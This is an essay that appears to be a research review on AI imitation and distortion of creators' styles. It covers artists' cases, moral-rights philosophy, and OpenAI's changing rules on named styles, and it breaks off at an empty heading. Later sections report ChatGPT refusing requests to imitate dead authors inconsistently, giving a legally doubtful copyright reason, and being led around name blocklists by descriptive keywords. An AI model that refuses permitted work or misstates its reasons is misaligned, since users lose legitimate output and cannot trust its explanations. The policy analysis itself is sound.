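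In October 2022 a fan sent her an AI image made with her name as a prompt. The fan meant no harm and the picture was imperfect, yet she felt violated by this too. She objects to the imitation itself because her style came from her education, the comics she read as a child and many small choices, including a striped shirt borrowed from *Calvin and Hobbes*. She also objects that a generator, which produces several pictures in seconds, would remove a protection she had in 2016. Somebody had to edit or draw each racist strip then, and the effort slowed her harassers enough for her to outpace them and save her career.

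Her practical argument is the stronger reason to treat distortion separately. It doesn't depend on the idea that a style belongs to the person who developed it, and a system that refused racist cartoons in her style but allowed a fan's picture of her cat would restore some of the protection she lost. That system would not answer her personal objection or help with the strip in which only the words were changed, which anyone can make with ordinary editing software.

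### Nick Cave and the fan's song

In January 2023 a fan sent the songwriter Nick Cave a lyric that ChatGPT had written in his style, full of sinners, saints, angels' blood and the fires of hell. Cave had already received dozens of these. He replied in *Issue #218* (2023) of his newsletter, The Red Hand Files, "This song sucks", and called the lyric "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human".

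Cave argued that songs come out of suffering and that a machine has endured nothing. In his view, even a lyric that nobody could tell from one of his own would be a replication. He did not claim that the lyric misrepresented his beliefs or damaged his reputation, though the words he used about it sound like an integrity complaint. He did admit to liking one line, about having the fire of hell in his eyes.

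Nick Cave still objects to AI songs, even as the technology has improved. In April 2026, in *Issue #359* of The Red Hand Files, he thought they were "too good", or soon would be, and perhaps even better than human ones, yet "entirely devoid of soul". He no longer mentioned imitations of himself. He objects to what happens to music when listeners stop needing a human struggle behind it, and this applies equally to songs that imitate no one.

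The contrast between Cave and Andersen matters if artists are to decide what counts as distortion. French courts normally accept the author's word, so Cave's "mockery" would be enough. But he would say the same of any AI lyric in his style, so a provider that took his word could never generate one. To separate distortion from imitation, the provider would have to ask what the lyric makes him appear to say, and Mark's lyric doesn't make Cave appear to say anything he has visibly rejected.

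### What surveys have asked

Surveys of creators mostly measure worries about income and consent. In a University of Cambridge survey of 258 published British novelists, which Clementine Collett published in November 2025, 51% thought generative AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39% said it had already reduced their income. Fifty-nine percent said they knew that companies had trained AI on their work without permission or payment.

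Creators often lose income to AI that isn't imitating anyone in particular. The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed about 800 writers, illustrators and translators in January 2024, and 26% of the illustrators and 36% of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. A publisher can replace a translator with a chatbot without copying her style, as can a magazine that only needs a generic drawing of a fox and would otherwise have hired an illustrator. Even a rule against all requests for a named creator's style would not prevent most of this loss.

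Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago asked more than 1,000 artists directly about AI imitation for their 2023 paper on Glaze, a tool that slightly alters pictures so that AI models learn the wrong style from them. Of these artists, 97% expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure, and 88% thought it would discourage new students. The researchers recruited largely through artists' own networks, which probably favoured people who were already worried.

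Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues interviewed 20 visual artists, writers and programmers for their 2025 paper on AI governance, focusing on consent, credit and compensation. A sample this small can show which concerns exist but not how common each one is.

Buyers seem to dislike AI imitation for profit. The Hungarian gallery ArtBridge surveyed 187 people online, and over 93% found it unacceptable to imitate an artist's style with AI and sell the results, according to RTL.hu's *A művészek attól tartanak, hogy az AI lenyúlja a stílusukat* (2026). Most respondents were women with degrees who already knew the gallery, so they don't represent the Hungarian public. The question also combined imitation with selling, so the result doesn't show which one people minded. The gallery's founder, Eszter Zborai, says some of her artists fear being copied or no longer being needed, while a minority already use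 AI tools.

None of these figures separates dislike of imitation from dislike of hostile imitation. A better survey would show artists several requests for images in their style, such as a harmless picture for a child, an openly labelled advertisement for something they oppose and a racist cartoon, and ask which ones a system should refuse. Without such data, the evidence that artists see distortion as a distinct wrong comes mainly from individual statements like Andersen's.

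### What creators' organisations ask for

Creators' organisations have focused on the use of creators' work to train AI. More than 10,000 people signed a 2023 open letter from the Authors Guild, the main professional body for American writers, asking AI companies to get writers' permission and pay them. In October 2024 a statement organised by Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former AI executive, called unlicensed training an unjust threat to creators' livelihoods. More than 10,000 people had signed it at its launch, including the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA. The Concept Art Association, which represents artists in film and games, has lobbied in Washington for similar rules on consent and pay.

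The Authors Guild's advice to its members comes closer to an integrity principle. It tells writers not to use AI to mimic other writers' distinctive style or voice in ways that harm those writers' works, and warns that doing so could lead to legal claims. The advice covers only harmful imitation, but it doesn't define harm. Many cheap imitations could reduce a novelist's sales, while a single racist pastiche could damage her reputation without affecting her sales. The advice is also meant for writers who use AI, so it doesn't settle what AI companies should refuse.

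### Creators who invite imitation

Some musicians have invited people to imitate them with AI, subject to conditions. In 2021 the American composer Holly Herndon released Holly+, a model of her own voice that anybody could use to turn a recording into her singing. She set up an online cooperative whose members share the proceeds and vote on which works to approve as official. Herndon supports imitation but takes a strict view of consent, and she co-founded Spawning, the company behind the website on which Andersen found her own comics in a training dataset.

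The Canadian musician Grimes went further in April 2023, the month "Heart on My Sleeve" appeared. She told her followers that they could use an AI version of her voice without penalty, and offered to split royalties equally on any successful song. She soon added that she might have songs with really toxic lyrics taken down, and that she didn't want to be responsible for a Nazi anthem unless it was somehow a joke.

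Her case is useful because she had given up most of the other objections. She had consented, would share the income, and knew that listeners would hear an AI version of her. She still objected to certain messages in her voice, though she allowed satire. This is only one case, and it concerns a voice, not a way of drawing, but it shows that a person can consistently welcome imitation and object to distortion.

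### Opt-in with conditions

Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) at Sony AI have proposed a system that would let every creator set conditions, much as Grimes did. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* argues that consent to AI shouldn't be a single yes or no. At present, a creator who lets a company train on her work in effect agrees to every later use of the model, and one who refuses loses any benefit from it.

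Opting out also works badly. The usual method is a file on a website that lists the pages automated crawlers should leave alone. But the website's owner controls that file, copies of the work appear on other sites, and some crawlers ignore the file. Researchers have found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in one large training dataset.

The Sony group would add a check when a user makes a request. The system would assume that the creator had refused unless she had opted in. Software agents would then compare what the user intends with the creator's conditions, and the model would produce the picture or song only if the two matched. Creators could also set conditions on where people may publish the results, which would require platforms such as YouTube and Spotify to cooperate. The group tests the idea in a case study on music.

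Under such a system, the illustrator might allow forest scenes for schools, charge a fee for greetings cards and refuse fur advertising. The proposal mentions uses that violate a creator's values, damage her brand or compete with her livelihood, so it addresses income and degradation as well as consent. Nobody would have to guess her wishes, because she would state them in advance.

Its weakest point is the check on intention. A fur trader could ask for cheerful foxes in her style and add the slogan later in another program. Only the controls on publication could then catch the leaflet. Conditions set by rights holders may also fail to protect authors. Eros, which gave *Raanjhanaa* its new ending, would have set the conditions for that film, and the director would have had no say.

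If the default refusal covered style, the lesser-known illustrator with the wobbly line could again need the famous one's permission to use an AI tool. A creator who could refuse any use that offends her values could also block satire that mocks her. Hutiri and colleagues accept that national laws protect some uses whatever the rights holder prefers, so a working system would need exceptions that creators could not override.

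## Is distorting a style a different wrong from imitating it?

A creator can welcome imitation and still object to distortion, as Grimes did, but objecting to something doesn't show that it wrongs you. Philosophers have discussed why authors should control what happens to their works and what an artistic style is, but mostly in separate papers, and the papers on style rarely discuss wrongs. Anyone who thinks distortion is a separate wrong therefore needs to draw on both discussions.

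### Speaking in another person's name

Immanuel Kant suffered from unlicensed reprints of his books and had a personal interest in stopping them. He nevertheless rejected the idea of intellectual property, according to a commentary in Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive. In *Of the Injustice of Counterfeiting Books* (1785), Kant accepted that whoever buys a book owns that copy and may burn it in front of the author. But he thought a book was also a speech from the author to the public, which the publisher merely delivers. His argument against the reprinter runs as follows:

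1. Anyone who conducts another person's business in that person's name, and against their will, must give up the profits and make good the losses.
2. To publish a book is to conduct the author's business in the author's name.
3. The unlicensed reprinter does this against the author's will.
4. The reprinter must therefore give up the profits and compensate whoever lost by it, which Kant thought was the authorised publisher.

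The argument about reprinting also applies to distortion. A publisher who rewrites a chapter and leaves the author's name on the cover makes the author say something he never said. But Kant did not object to someone who reworks a book so heavily that it becomes a new one and publishes it under his own name, because the reviser then speaks for himself.

Kant gave pictures much less protection than books, because he counted a book as an act and a drawing as a thing. He thought that anyone who had lawfully acquired a drawing could copy it and sell the copies in his own name, without mentioning the artist. He would have let the fur traders reprint the illustrator's own foxes as well as draw new ones in her manner. Imitating a writer is closer to what worried him. If somebody publishes a chatbot's essay under a living novelist's name, he makes her speak against her will, but he doesn't if he signs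 it himself and adds "in the manner of" followed by her name.

The philosopher Hannah Carnegy-Arbuthnott argues in *In Defence of Honour?* (2023) that, on a Kantian view, an author can object to a distorted text only when it appears as the author's own. She imagines a society in which everyone publishes anonymously. Readers there might think more clearly, since famous names couldn't sway them, and no author could complain of a distorted text, because no text would carry an author's name. Kant's argument therefore gives strong grounds for objecting to false attribution, but it gives the illustrator no grounds for objecting to a racist cartoon whose maker admits to having made it.

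### The work as part of its author

The usual justification for moral rights is that a work reflects its creator's personality. This applies to pictures as well as books and doesn't depend on anyone being deceived. Haidar and Jiva rely on it when they say that AI imitation compromises artists' identification with their own work.

The idea is hard to apply to style. Its defenders have struggled to explain what an author's personality is or how it gets into a work. If it gets in through line, colour and choice of subject, the forest scene takes as much of the illustrator's personality as the racist cartoon does, so under this theory either both pictures wrong the illustrator or neither does.

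A newer version does separate distortion from imitation. C4SIF's *Moral Rights Another IP Abomination* (2026), a post on a blog that opposes intellectual property altogether, quotes the abstract of a law article that treats moral rights as limited "rights of impression management". On this account, the law protects the social self that a person creates and maintains through dealings with others. The fur leaflet disturbs the public's impression of the illustrator, while a forest scene leaves it roughly as it was. The difficulty is that other people, such as reviewers and former friends, affect our reputations all the time, and nobody has a general right to stop them.

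Carnegy-Arbuthnott's own argument explains better why creative work might deserve special treatment. Once a legal system treats published works as the expression of identifiable people, publishing becomes one way people shape their community's norms. Distorting a work then interferes with its author's standing as a contributor to those norms. She contrasts this with defamation, where a person is judged by norms that already exist. Few people think it disgraceful to draw for a furrier, so the leaflet might not harm the illustrator's reputation. On Carnegy-Arbuthnott's view, what matters is that it would still contradict what the illustrator has been trying to persuade people of.

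Like Kant, she writes about works that the public attributes to their authors, and she doesn't extend the argument to style. Extending it would require a reason to think that a manner of drawing expresses something by itself.

### Style as an expression of ideals

Many critics have held that a style expresses the artist's personality. Riggle (2015), in *Personal Style and Artistic Style*, rejects this with the example of Tolstoy, who seems to have been intolerant and quick to complain, yet treated the characters of *Anna Karenina* with great compassion. Riggle proposes that an artist's style expresses her ideals for her art. Hopkins and Riggle (2021), in *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals*, describe these ideals as conceptions of artistic excellence that guide her work, such as making it bold, calming or economical. She need not be clear about them before she starts, and often discovers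 them by seeing which changes strike her as right.

One of Hopkins and Riggle's examples is El Greco's turbulent clouds, which express his taste for exaggeration. If a pupil painted identical clouds only because El Greco taught him to, the clouds would belong to El Greco's style but not to the pupil's. Hopkins and Riggle also separate what puts a work in a style from whose style it is, so forgers and workshop assistants can work in someone else's style. In their view, other artists have reason to learn from a new style in developing their own, but no obligation to copy it.

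Neither paper argues that misusing a style wrongs the artist, but the theory supplies the missing part of such an argument:

1. An artist's style expresses the ideals she has for her art.
2. People who know her work see those ideals in anything that is recognisably in her manner, including an imitation.
3. A picture that uses her manner for a purpose opposed to those ideals presents her manner as standing for something she rejects.
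4. Doing this without her consent, and without a good enough reason, wrongs her.
5. A harmless imitation doesn't do it, so distortion involves a wrong that imitation alone does not.

The third step needs the most care, because ideals for one's art differ from moral or political convictions. Suppose the illustrator wants her drawings to be delicate and funny, and also happens to oppose fur farming. A delicate, funny leaflet for the fur trade would satisfy every ideal she has for her art. The argument works only if opposing cruelty is part of her drawings' purpose, as it might be if her books show foxes as neighbours with kettles and front doors. This restriction is probably sensible, and it means that a creator's dislike of a message doesn't by itself make the use of her style a distortion.

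The second step faces a difficulty peculiar to machines, because their work may not have style at all. But the argument doesn't need the AI picture to express anything, only that viewers think of the illustrator and what she stands for. On one traditional view, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Style and personality* describes, even a perfect forgery has no style because it is a deliberate imitation and doesn't express its maker's self. Hopkins and Riggle leave open whether a computer's work can exhibit style, and suggest that people who find style in it may be extending a habit they formed with human art.

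The last step has a gap too. One of an artist's ideals may be that people should make art by hand and with effort, and then every AI imitation offends against her ideals, however kindly meant. Nick Cave's objection is close to this. Hopkins and Riggle's discussion of flaws in an artist's own work suggests a reply. A work can express an ideal it fails to meet, because the attempt shows what the goal was. A fan's lifeless picture of the illustrator's woods is a poor attempt at what she does, whereas the racist cartoon isn't an attempt at it. The reply probably works for the illustrator, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the whole point of art is that a human makes it.

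Malevé's *Style and Revenge* (2024) questions the first step, arguing that a style is collective because people recognise one only through repetition and resemblance. An image model that responds to "in the style of Karla Ortiz" has learned from her pictures and from those of many other people who use similar effects. If dozens of illustrators contributed to the wobbly line and the three shades of green, it isn't obvious that the style expresses one person's ideals. The argument therefore covers only imitations that make people think of her in particular.

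### The case against a separate wrong

The law professor Amy Adler opposes the right of integrity itself. In the introduction to *Against Moral Rights* (2009), she complains that scholars take the value of moral rights "as gospel" and mostly ask for more of them (quoted in Illicit Cultural Property, *Adler on Moral Rights*, 2009). She argues that such laws "endanger art in the name of protecting it" (excerpted in Tushnet, *Amy Adler on moral rights*, 2009). In her view, modifying and even destroying works can be artistically important, as can freeing art from the artist's control. She has held to this position, and in a 2024 essay, *Moral Rights*, she calls these rights a misfit within American copyright law.

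Good evidence supports her claim about artistic importance. In 2003 the British artists Jake and Dinos Chapman showed a set of Goya's *Disasters of War* etchings on which they had drawn the heads of clowns and puppies. In *The Ballad of Black Tom* (2016), Victor LaValle retells one of H. P. Lovecraft's most racist stories with a Black man from Harlem at its centre. Lovecraft would have hated the book, which is a large part of its value.

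Her argument is even stronger for styles than for works, since an imitation leaves every original intact. She shows that good art can come from treating other people's creations with disrespect, and that the law should allow for this. But a fur leaflet isn't good art merely because it is disrespectful, and an act can wrong somebody even when the law is right to permit it.

Some philosophers accept the French and Kantian view that authors have rights over what they express, but deny that it helps artists against AI. They object that if the illustrator may control her style because she invented it, she may also control it against human imitators, including artists who absorb her manner while learning to make something of their own. Almost all artists work like this, so much ordinary art would violate the supposed right.

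This is a serious problem for anyone who claims control over a style as such. It is a much smaller problem for the narrower claim about distortion, which doesn't depend on whether a machine made the image. If a human cartoonist drew the racist cartoon by hand in the illustrator's style, he would wrong her in the same way. That consequence is easy to accept, because few human artists use a living colleague's style against her, and those who do are mostly parodists.

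Parody is a harder case. In *A Christmas Garland* (1912), Max Beerbohm parodied living authors, including Rudyard Kipling, whose politics and love of force he detested. In the Kipling piece, the narrator cheers on a policeman who arrests Father Christmas. Beerbohm copied no particular story and deceived nobody, but he meant to make Kipling look bad. The definition of distortion that fits the racist cartoon seems to fit this parody too. But a rule that protected Kipling from it would have protected him from criticism, and parody has little value if its target must approve it.

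Beerbohm used Kipling's manner to make a claim about Kipling, which readers could check against Kipling's own books. The racist cartoon uses the illustrator's style only to comment on other people and makes no claim about her. This difference helps fill in the fourth step of the argument, since criticism of a creator is a good enough reason to use her manner against her. It doesn't settle every case, though. A satirist may want a beloved children's style because its innocence makes an attack on a government more effective, and European law allows such parody, subject to the limit on discriminatory messages that the court recognised in *Deckmyn*.

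The simplest objection is that the wrong is always deception. On this view, people resent distortion because it misleads others about the creator, and an honest label removes the wrong. Kant's argument and most legal rules about passing off support this view. Deception also explains much of the harm that the edited strips did to Sarah Andersen.

### Changing one feature at a time

One way to test the deception objection is to suppose that everyone who sees a picture also reads, and believes, a notice that the illustrator had no part in it and opposes its message. The question is then what complaint she would still have. Brendan Loper's complaint about his signature on ChatGPT's cartoons would disappear, as would most of what made the *Evening Standard* column unlawful. Two parts of the complaint about the racist cartoon would remain.

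One is the association. The cartoonist Matt Furie's Pepe the Frog began as an easygoing character in a comic, but by 2016 racists had used him so often that the Anti-Defamation League listed some versions as hate symbols. Few people thought Furie had drawn those versions or agreed with them. He still lost the use of the character, and in 2017 he drew Pepe's funeral. Because Pepe is a character and not a style, copyright gave Furie some remedies that the illustrator wouldn't have. But his case shows that an image can lose its meaning for its maker without anyone being deceived about who is responsible.

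The other part is insult. Taking a style that someone spent a career developing and using it for something she despises expresses contempt for her, and the label does nothing to soften that. Insults are not usually grave wrongs, and people are often entitled to deliver them. By the label test, then, deception accounts for most of the harm in a typical case, and degradation accounts for a smaller part that a label can't remove. In practice, a label removes less of the harm than the test assumes, because anyone can crop a caption off a picture before passing it on.

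A labelled forest scene and a labelled racist cartoon in an illustrator's style are equally honest and borrow equally from her, so neither the deception objection nor the basic personality theory distinguishes them. They differ only under the argument from ideals and the social version of the personality theory. Without a label, the gap becomes much wider. If a reader wrongly thinks she drew a pleasant forest, the mistake is slightly in her favour or at worst a commercial nuisance. If he thinks she drew the cartoon, she has to answer for it. Carnegy-Arbuthnott, following the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, describes the wrong of defamation as putting people in a position to answer for wrongs they haven't done. Degradation therefore matters partly because it determines how bad a deception is, which is why the two are so hard to separate in real disputes.

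The argument changes when the creator is dead. Legal systems differ on how long moral rights last. French moral rights are perpetual, whereas German ones, according to Cotter, end with copyright, seventy years after the author's death. Suppose somebody makes the racist cartoon in the style of Beatrix Potter, who died in 1943. Potter can't be harassed by phone or have her next book cancelled. She also isn't trying to persuade anyone of anything new, so Carnegy-Arbuthnott's argument about standing loses much of its force. A living illustrator faces all these harms, and she may also change how she draws to avoid them, as Andersen did.

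Other parts of the argument don't depend on Potter being alive. People can still be misled about what she drew, and her books still express her ideals to children who read them. Kant thought that if a publisher issued a dead author's book in mutilated or falsified form, the public could force him to do better. This claim belongs to readers, who want to know what the author really said, so an honest label satisfies it.

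A creator's being alive can also make distortion less of a concern. A living creator can answer it in public, which is a reason to be more careful about misattributing things to the dead, who can't. People can also ask a living creator what she minds, whereas with the dead they must guess or ask heirs, whose interests may differ.

The reasons against distortion don't change overnight when a creator dies. If the illustrator died on Monday, a leaflet printed on Tuesday would hurt her family and betray what she cared about almost as much as it would have the week before. Philosophers disagree about whether the dead themselves can be harmed. Even those who think they can would probably agree that the reasons fade as the people who knew the creator die and the work becomes common property, as Homer's has. A creator's being alive is a good rough sign that most of the reasons against distortion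 apply at full strength, but it isn't what makes distortion wrong.

Publication matters more than any other feature except the message. If a user generates the racist cartoon, laughs at it and deletes it, he misleads no one, and no one comes to associate the illustrator with it. Kant would find nothing to object to, because for him the wrong lay in addressing the public in another's name. The argument from ideals also depends on an audience. We might still think badly of the user's character, but we would think much the same if he had imitated nobody. The exception is a picture he sends only to the illustrator. Almost no one else sees it, and she knows she didn't draw it, but the insult to her is no weaker, so a private message can be the purest case of degradation without deception.

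The target's status matters in more than one way. Carnegy-Arbuthnott worries especially about people with little commercial power, whose contributions others can buy up or drown out. A famous author can quickly get her denial into the newspapers, but a webcomic artist with five thousand readers can't, and a hostile imitation may reach more people than she ever has. Deceiving the public about her is therefore worse. Criticism is also worth more when its target is powerful, which strengthens Beerbohm's case against Kipling and would weaken the case of someone who did the same to a schoolteacher's self-published poems.

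A style can be distorted only if an audience recognises it, so a rule against distortion mostly protects people who have already succeeded. Malevé describes an art world that relies on a mass of unrecognised workers who resemble the celebrated few. If one of these workers has the same wobbly line as the famous illustrator, a hostile picture in that line will count as an attack on the illustrator. The argument from ideals is sound enough here, but in practice it leaves out many of the people with the least power to defend themselves.

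### What cheap imitation changes

People reportedly used the name of Greg Rutkowski, a painter of fantasy scenes, in prompts more than 400,000 times in 2022, a figure that Malevé repeats. Most of them presumably just wanted a fantasy picture. If even one in a thousand of those prompts had been meant to harm him, that would still have been more than 400 hostile pictures.

Numbers like these weaken the argument that a machine may do for everybody whatever one human may do by hand, because an act that is harmless when one person does it can cause damage when thousands do. In *AI Art is Theft*, Goetze (2024) calls image generators an unethical kind of labour theft, and scale is central to his complaint. But his argument concerns artists' labour and livelihoods, so it applies to friendly imitations as much as to hostile ones. Rutkowski can lose commissions to a large number of pleasant dragons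 in his style. Scale alone therefore doesn't make distortion a different wrong from imitation.

As imitations become more common, the balance of the wrong shifts from deception toward degradation. While they are rare, people who see a picture in the illustrator's manner will assume it is hers, and one unlabelled cartoon can do great harm. Once they are common, viewers stop making that assumption, and she becomes less vulnerable to impersonation. But each hostile picture still adds to what people think of when they see her real foxes, even if they know she drew none of the hostile ones. If this is right, labels will matter less over time, because more of the wrong will be degradation, which they can't cure.

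AI imitation removes the effort that slowed Andersen's harassers, and it probably also changes who imitates. The people who spent months or years learning to draw like somebody else were mostly admirers, students and forgers. A generator lets hostile people skip that training. It also lets parodists who can't draw skip it, which is a gain, because mocking a famous artist in her own style previously required a talent close to hers.

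Scale also makes responsibility harder to assign. If ten thousand strangers each make one picture that links the illustrator's style with racism, each has done her a small wrong, and none can undo the combined harm. The company that runs the generator is in a different position because its system produced all ten thousand pictures.

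## How do AI providers and creative platforms treat requests for a named style?

Companies that run AI generators mostly decide style requests by checking whose name the user typed. Such a rule blocks a racist cartoon in an illustrator's style, but it also blocks a harmless forest scene. A user who describes her wobbly ink line and three shades of green without naming her may get either picture. OpenAI has changed its rules several times since 2023, and the changes illustrate fairly well what name checks can and can't do.

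### OpenAI's living-artist rule

When OpenAI added the image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, it made the system decline requests for the style of a living artist. In its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the system's risks and safeguards, OpenAI acknowledged that using an artist's name in a prompt could produce pictures resembling that artist's work, and that this worried creative people. It illustrated the point with two pictures of cats, one from a prompt that mentions Picasso and one from the same prompt without his name. OpenAI also promised to maintain a blocklist of living artists' names. The rule did not cover dead artists.

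ChatGPT could decline to pass a request on to DALL·E 3, and separate programs could block forbidden text or images. ChatGPT also rewrote requests before passing them on, so a request for the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey became one for "a professional basketball player". Outside testers still obtained pictures of public figures by using key words that suggested whom they wanted. The same method should work at least as well for a style, since an artist's line, palette and favourite subject are easier to describe than a face.

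A blocklist also covers only the artists it names. A famous illustrator will probably be on it, while a webcomic artist with five thousand readers may not be. She has some accidental protection, because a model trained on few of her captioned pictures won't have linked her name to her style. But she loses that protection once a user can upload her drawings and ask for more like them.

The image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 accepted pictures as well as text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) kept the refusal for living artists, describing it as a conservative approach while the company learned how the creative community used the tool. As worded, the rule covers any attempt to get a living artist's style, so uploading a page of the illustrator's book should trigger it even if the user never types her name. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the refusal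 worked, with or without a name.

The same card describes a looser rule on public figures. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI had tried to block all images of public figures. From March 2025 it allowed images of adult public figures but still tried to block those that broke its policies on violence, hateful imagery or erotic content, and it let people opt out of being depicted. OpenAI hoped this would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

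OpenAI therefore began to judge pictures of a person largely by their content, but it still judged imitations of style by which artist was being imitated. As a result, if the illustrator is a public figure and hasn't opted out, a user may have ChatGPT draw her in a mink coat to call her a hypocrite, but may not have it draw a fox in her style for a child's birthday card.

### Studio styles and Joanne Jang's reasons

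The living-artist rule had a large gap because it didn't cover studio styles, such as the one imitated in the Ghibli pictures of March 2025. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it allowed studio styles because people had used them for "truly delightful and inspired original fan creations".

ChatGPT didn't apply this consistently. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* describes tests in which some requests for Ghibli-style pictures produced a copyright warning and others went through. The Decoder suspected that the language model produced the warnings without OpenAI intending it. A chatbot's explanation of a refusal is therefore weak evidence of the company's policy, and this also applies to the refusals to imitate authors' styles a year later.

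There is some reason to treat studios differently, since many people create a studio's style, but most people associate Ghibli's style with Hayao Miyazaki, who is alive. OpenAI's rule should have blocked requests for "Miyazaki", but users could get much the same picture by asking for "Studio Ghibli". The rule also allowed studio styles regardless of content, so it covered both family portraits and the White House's image of a weeping detainee, unless some other policy applied.

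Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the looser image rules that week. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025), she described a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards preventing real-world harm. She gave three reasons:

- OpenAI's staff should not be the arbiters of what people may create, because users always find good uses that the staff had not imagined.
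- Small everyday benefits, such as a better meme, shouldn't have to justify themselves against a hypothetical worst case.
- Companies rarely count what people lose when a tool refuses them, because nobody sees the pictures that were never made.

Jang's post doesn't mention artists or studios, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI treats them differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* notes that she didn't discuss copyright either, and suggests that competition from xAI's more permissive Grok and the political mood in the United States may also have influenced the change.

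Her argument is hard to square with the living-artist rule, which is a blanket refusal. A fan who wants the illustrator's woods on a birthday card loses a small pleasure because of what some other user might do. Her argument also raises a problem for an integrity principle, because somebody at the company, or the model itself, would have to decide which uses distort a creator's style.

One of Jang's examples shows how that judgement can go wrong. Earlier models refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" or "make this person heavier", which implied that being Asian or heavy was offensive. A system that guessed at what degrades an illustrator could make the same mistake by refusing to put two fathers or a wheelchair into her fox family, when she might be delighted. For public figures, Jang's answer was to let each person decide through the opt-out list. OpenAI could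 have offered living artists the same choice, but its rule in effect opted them all out, including any who would have liked the attention.

### The 2026 image cards

OpenAI's later reports on its image tools do not discuss artists' styles. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April, covers deepfakes, biological weapons and the marking of AI pictures, but has no passage on living artists. The later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* has none either. OpenAI tested the newer system in nine categories, including hate, extremism, political content and abuse. The last, "other", includes religious satire and compromising depictions of real people, but OpenAI does not list imitation of an artist there.

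OpenAI may well have kept the rule, because both cards focus on new risks and describe safeguards built on the same foundations as earlier ones. But an artist can't tell from the current cards whether ChatGPT still declines requests that use her name. The allowance seems to have continued at least for publications, since naming *The New Yorker* in the request that produced the Dolly Parton cartoon worked much as naming a studio would.

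According to the 2026 cards, OpenAI already runs the kind of check that a rule against distortion would need. Images 2.5 analyses an uploaded picture together with the request to catch malicious edits, and OpenAI trained the monitoring model to reason about a prompt's purpose. If a user uploads a page of the illustrator's book and asks for a swastika on the fox's scarf, the monitor should stop the edit under the rules on hateful imagery. It would do the same for a stock photograph of a fox, because the policy protects the people the symbol threatens and gives no separate weight to the illustrator.

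OpenAI also attaches metadata to its pictures that records where they came from, and with Images 2.5 it adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These marks can help show that Brendan Loper didn't draw a cartoon with his signature on it. But most people who see a picture in a social media feed will never check for a watermark.

### ChatGPT and the styles of authors

For years ChatGPT freely imitated authors' writing styles. Nick Cave's fans, for example, could easily get lyrics in his style. In July 2026 journalists found that ChatGPT no longer imitated authors as freely.

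The main source on ChatGPT's behaviour just before the change is a comparison of chatbots by the research outlet No Latency, published on 15 July. As The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026) reports, ChatGPT declined to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones, including some who had died recently. By 27 July, Ars Technica found it declining for dead authors as well. Other outlets then ran their own tests and got different results for the dead:

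- Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* describes a request for a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie, which ChatGPT declined on the ground that her works were still under copyright.
- Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, asked for the opening of the *Odyssey* in Stephen King's style and met a refusal, but had no difficulty with Christopher Marlowe or Shakespeare.
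- Spider's Web's *Chciałam tekst jak od Sapkowskiego czy Miłosza. ChatGPT* (2026), from a Polish technology site, reports refusals for the fantasy writer Andrzej Sapkowski, who is alive, and the poet Czesław Miłosz, who died in 2004.
- Hajdari, in *Copyright win*, an article for Euronews, cites a test by Fast Company in which ChatGPT declined to write like John Steinbeck.

| Author named | Died | Tester | ChatGPT's response |
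|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen King | Living | Ars Technica, Keverenge | Declined |
| J.K. Rowling, Amy Tan | Living | Ars Technica | Declined |
| Andrzej Sapkowski | Living | Spider's Web | Declined |
| Czesław Miłosz | 2004 | Spider's Web | Declined |
| Agatha Christie | 1976 | Engadget | Declined, citing copyright |
| John Steinbeck | 1968 | Fast Company | Declined |
| Ernest Hemingway | 1961 | Ars Technica | Declined |
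| Charles Dickens | 1870 | Ars Technica | Declined |
| William Shakespeare | 1616 | Keverenge | Complied |
| Christopher Marlowe | 1593 | Keverenge | Complied |

The Next Web concludes that OpenAI changed its restriction from living authors to authors still in copyright. That fits nearly every result, but not the one for Dickens, whose works have been out of copyright for more than a century. The explanation Engadget received from ChatGPT is also legally odd, because copyright in Christie's novels doesn't cover her style and, in the United States, has already expired on the earliest of them.

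The results have several possible explanations. OpenAI may have told the model not to imitate named authors closely without saying which ones, and the model may apply that instruction less strictly to Shakespeare, as common property, than to Dickens. The replies may also vary from one attempt to the next, as they did with Ghibli. A handful of tests can't settle this, and OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's request for comment.

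### What users get instead

When ChatGPT refuses a request, it usually offers something close to it. In place of a chapter by King, it proposed a story with atmospheric horror and small-town dread. It gave Fast Company's tester an unrequested substitute, a 750-word story of the Depression with stark naturalism, economic hardship and vivid rural landscapes.

The testers disagreed about how much difference the refusals make. Engadget thought the refusal looked more like a disclaimer than a hard no. Keverenge got a retelling of the *Odyssey* that ChatGPT described as capturing "the hallmarks of his style". Spider's Web found the Polish substitutes very unlike either author's writing, and Hajdari reports that the imitations often read flatter than the originals, with short paragraphs but none of the punch. She also notes that a user who describes an author's style without giving the name may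 still get the imitation.

When ChatGPT declines to copy King's exact style and offers its hallmarks instead, it gives him some protection against false association, because a story that reads only vaguely like his work is less likely to circulate as his. This does not prevent distortion, because a user could still request a story of small-town dread with a message King detests and get one that conveys it through those hallmarks. A reader who recognised his manner would make the connection despite the initial refusal.

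### Why OpenAI changed the rule for text

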